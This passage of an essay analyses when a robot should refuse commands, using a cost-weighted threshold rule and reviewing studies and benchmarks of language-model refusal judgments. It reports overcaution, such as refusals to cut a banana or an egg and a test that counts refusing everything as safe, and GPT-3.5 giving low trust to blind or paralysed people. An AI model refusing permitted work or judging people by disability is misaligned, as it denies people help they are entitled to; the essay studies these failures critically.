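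The rule also adds together harms to different people. A needless refusal harms the student, and a wrongful search harms the owner of the wallet. Under the rule, Pepper should open the wallet if *R* is above 72, so a large enough benefit to the student would outweigh the owner's privacy. People who think the owner has a right to privacy will object, and they could make that right part of the minimum that no calculation can override. They would probably want an exception for when the owner has collapsed and the wallet may contain a medical card.

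### Whether a share of raters can stand for p

The value of *p* for the hint came from the share of people who might object to it. Whether that is legitimate depends on what it means for compliance to be wrong.

If a rating means only that somebody will object, the share of people who would object is the right number to use. When half of all people would object to a hint, a randomly chosen bystander has a 50% chance of objecting. But a rule based on that share minimizes complaints, so a robot that follows it in a prejudiced town will do what prejudiced people want.

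If complying is wrong when most of the community opposes it, *p* is the probability that a majority is opposed. In the study by Wen and colleagues, 81 of the 100 participants opposed complying. If they were a random sample of the community and had all judged the same request, a majority of the community would almost certainly be opposed, so *p* would be close to 1 rather than 0.81.

Compliance might also be wrong whatever anyone thinks, in which case each rating is only a piece of evidence. An old argument by the mathematician Condorcet shows how far the share can then be from *p*. Suppose that complying is as likely to be wrong as not, and that each rater independently has a 60% chance of judging correctly. If 60 out of 100 raters say that complying is wrong, the Bayes factor is

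(0.6 / 0.4)^(60 − 40) = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

This makes *p* about 0.9997, although the share is only 0.6. The result is so high mainly because the calculation assumes that the raters are independent, which is false. They have all watched the same video, and many of them grew up with the same assumptions. If they share a prejudice, a thousand raters may be little more reliable than one.

So a share can serve as *p* only if the aim is to avoid objections. For any other aim, designers have to judge how reliable the raters are, which they can't do from the ratings alone.

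### Where ratings fit among a robot's checks

A robot also needs a procedure for applying a rule like this. Briggs and colleagues describe a proposal by Briggs and Scheutz that a robot check five conditions before accepting a command. Ratings would help with only some of these conditions.

| Check | Question for the robot | What ratings could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do this? | Nothing |
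| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | Nothing |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | Whose request should come first |
| Social role | Does my role oblige me to do it? | Whom people expect such a robot to obey |
| Permissibility | Would it violate a norm? | Evidence about *p* and, less directly, *W* |

The first two checks concern facts about the robot, such as whether Pepper is strong enough to carry a backpack, and raters' opinions don't change those facts. Ratings are more useful for social roles. Briggs and colleagues imagine a robot that wrongly obeys a stranger in the street who says "Please follow me." A survey could show which requests from strangers people think a robot should grant, such as giving directions, though the robot's owner would usually have the final say.

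In this scheme, a command has to pass every check, so a robot that simply applied the checks in turn would never weigh one harm against another. In another example from Briggs and colleagues, a care home resident asks a robot to follow her because she needs help in her room. They think the robot would be wrong to go, because it has been told to stay available in the common area. They are right if she wants a curtain drawn, but if she has chest pains, a needless refusal could kill her. Suppose that *p* is 0.9, *W* is 1 and *R* is 100. The threshold is then 0.99, so the robot should go with her even though it is probably neglecting its duties. At the very least, it should ask what is wrong or call a nurse.

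Briggs and colleagues suggest a way to handle such cases in their retelling of Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround." The robot Speedy has orders to collect selenium on Mercury, and in their version it reports that it can't because caustic vapors could damage it. An engineer answers that the crew may die without the selenium, and Speedy goes. In terms of the threshold rule, the refusal prompted the engineer to tell the robot how large *R* was. This works well if the requester is honest, but a student who wants to see inside a wallet could invent an emergency.

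The robot may also be unsure whether the request violates a norm, or whether the requester realizes that it does. Briggs and colleagues say the robot should then soften its response considerably, look for more evidence or ask a question.

For the permissibility check, they want the robot to have explicit principles it can cite when it refuses. They criticize systems that learn only from people's behavior or preferences, because these have no principles to cite. A robot trained directly on ratings would have the same defect. It might predict that 90% of people would object to opening the wallet and still be unable to say that the contents are private. Designers would do better to use ratings to write and test the norms, and to give the robot those norms.

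Norms of this kind can depend on the setting. Jackson's thesis describes software that combines a module for recognizing what sort of place the robot is in with a planner that works out the steps of a task without breaking norms. He and his colleagues tested it on a Clearpath Husky robot. A robot with this software could refuse to discuss question 7 in the exam room and explain it in the library afterwards.

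### Robots run by language models

A language model makes the permissibility check much easier to build, because a designer can describe the situation and ask the model whether the request is acceptable. Wen and colleagues tried something close to this with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. For each of their eight scenarios, they gave it five possible robot replies and asked it to rank them by appropriateness. One reply agreed to the request, one refused without a reason, and the other three refused and gave the robot's role, the circumstances or both as the reason.

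GPT-4 ranked agreeing last in seven of the eight scenarios. In the pharmacy, it ranked agreeing fourth, above a refusal on the grounds that a good teammate will not help another teammate dispense medication. That is a bad reason, since helping is exactly what a good teammate in a pharmacy usually does. But a bad reason only confuses the pharmacist, whereas agreeing could injure Tim. (The text of the paper says that the refusal without a reason always came fourth or fifth, but the table of rankings puts it third in four scenarios.)

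These rankings are out of date, because several generations of models have followed GPT-4. The test was also limited, since every scenario contained a request that the researchers considered improper, and a model that objected to everything would have done just as well. Wen and colleagues recommend language models only as a "first line of defense" for spotting improper requests. They advise against relying on the models to work out *why* a request is improper, or presenting them as authorities, because people accept a robot's answers too readily.

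Azeem and colleagues included ordinary tasks, such as making coffee and washing dishes, alongside 31 harmful ones. They tested chatbots available in December 2023.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks called acceptable, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 |

The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences between chatbots may be due to chance. The chatbots were better at recognizing a harm when the task named it, as in "physical theft," than when the task described the act, as in collecting people's credit cards.

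The chatbots wrongly approved or rejected about a fifth of the tasks when they rated only how difficult each task was, but about an eighth when they also had to say whether it was acceptable. A designer who wants a model to consider whether a task is acceptable should therefore ask it directly, rather than assume it will do so while planning the task.

The same researchers found that a model's judgments can depend on who is involved. When asked how much a robot should trust a person it was working with, GPT-3.5 gave low trust to people described as blind or paralyzed. A model with this bias might estimate a higher *p* for a request from a blind person than for the same request from a sighted person.

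### Judging robots by a vote

Sermanet and colleagues built a much larger test, the ASIMOV benchmark. They started from photographs of homes and offices, injury reports from American hospitals, and dilemmas like those in science fiction. AI models turned these into situations and instructions, such as telling a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. People voted on whether the instructions were undesirable, and a model's score is the percentage of those verdicts it matched.

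Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 83.6% when the researchers asked it whether each instruction was undesirable. They also gave it a *constitution*, a set of written rules, and asked whether the instruction broke any of them. It scored 87.7% with a long constitution that AI models had written and amended, and 86.3% with one that consisted only of the words "Do no harm." Under ordinary conditions, what the model has already learned about right and wrong seems to matter more than the details of the rules. Detailed rules help more when somebody tries to manipulate the model. Sermanet and colleagues propose that a separate, protected system check every instruction before the robot acts.

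Written rules have the advantage that people can read and change them. One of the generated constitutions requires the robot to respect people's privacy and property, which would cover the wallet. It also requires the robot to follow instructions carefully, which slightly favors giving the hint. Neither rule specifies what to do when the two conflict.

### Whose judgments the tests use

These tests need a standard for what a robot should refuse, and the people who set it differ from test to test. The tests also differ in how they treat needless refusals, and deciding this amounts to choosing a value for *R*.

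| Test | Who sets the standard | How it treats a needless refusal | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The researchers chose the requests, and 100 online participants judged them | Doesn't test for it | None |
| Azeem and colleagues | The researchers | As safe, so R = 0 | 0 |
| Sermanet and colleagues | People who voted on each instruction | As one error, like a wrongful approval, so R = W | 0.5 |

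With *R* at zero, a robot should refuse whenever there is any chance that complying is wrong. A robot that refused every task would meet all the safety criteria that Azeem and colleagues set. They compare their approach to testing aircraft, where a single failure of a critical part grounds the plane. Such a strict rule makes sense for requests to poison someone or take away their wheelchair, but it would make a robot useless for any task people disagree about.

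A percentage score has the opposite problem, because it gives the same weight to an unnecessary refusal to cut a banana, which Sermanet and colleagues saw in a live demonstration, and approval of a request to cut somebody's hand. Two models could both score 90% even if one erred by being too cautious and the other by being dangerous.

Azeem and colleagues classified the tasks themselves and acknowledge that the line between acceptable and unacceptable tasks isn't always clear. They counted rearranging the keys on someone's keyboard as an acceptable practical joke, but noted that some people would find it distasteful and that repeated jokes could become harassment. Participants found even Riley's harmless prank somewhat wrong on average, so some of them might well have wanted a robot to refuse the keyboard prank.

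A vote involves more people, but it reduces their opinions to a single verdict. In another live demonstration, the model objected to cutting an egg because of a rule in its constitution against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues don't call this a mistake, since people disagree about using animals for food. A yes-or-no verdict can't record that disagreement, and a model that correctly reported an even split would get no credit.

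The voters also judged only situations that AI models had written. Starting from hospital reports keeps some of those situations close to real accidents. But hospital reports wouldn't include something like a robot looking in a person's wallet, so requests that are improper without being dangerous may be underrepresented.

Sermanet and colleagues say the voters have to represent the people a robot will serve. Collecting votes from many places and groups was beyond the scope of their work, and they expect each organization that uses such robots will have to hold its own vote. A care home could do this, and it should also ask the residents how much it would matter to them if the robot refused. A vote on whether an instruction is undesirable doesn't estimate *R*, and the residents are the ones who would have to wait for a nurse.
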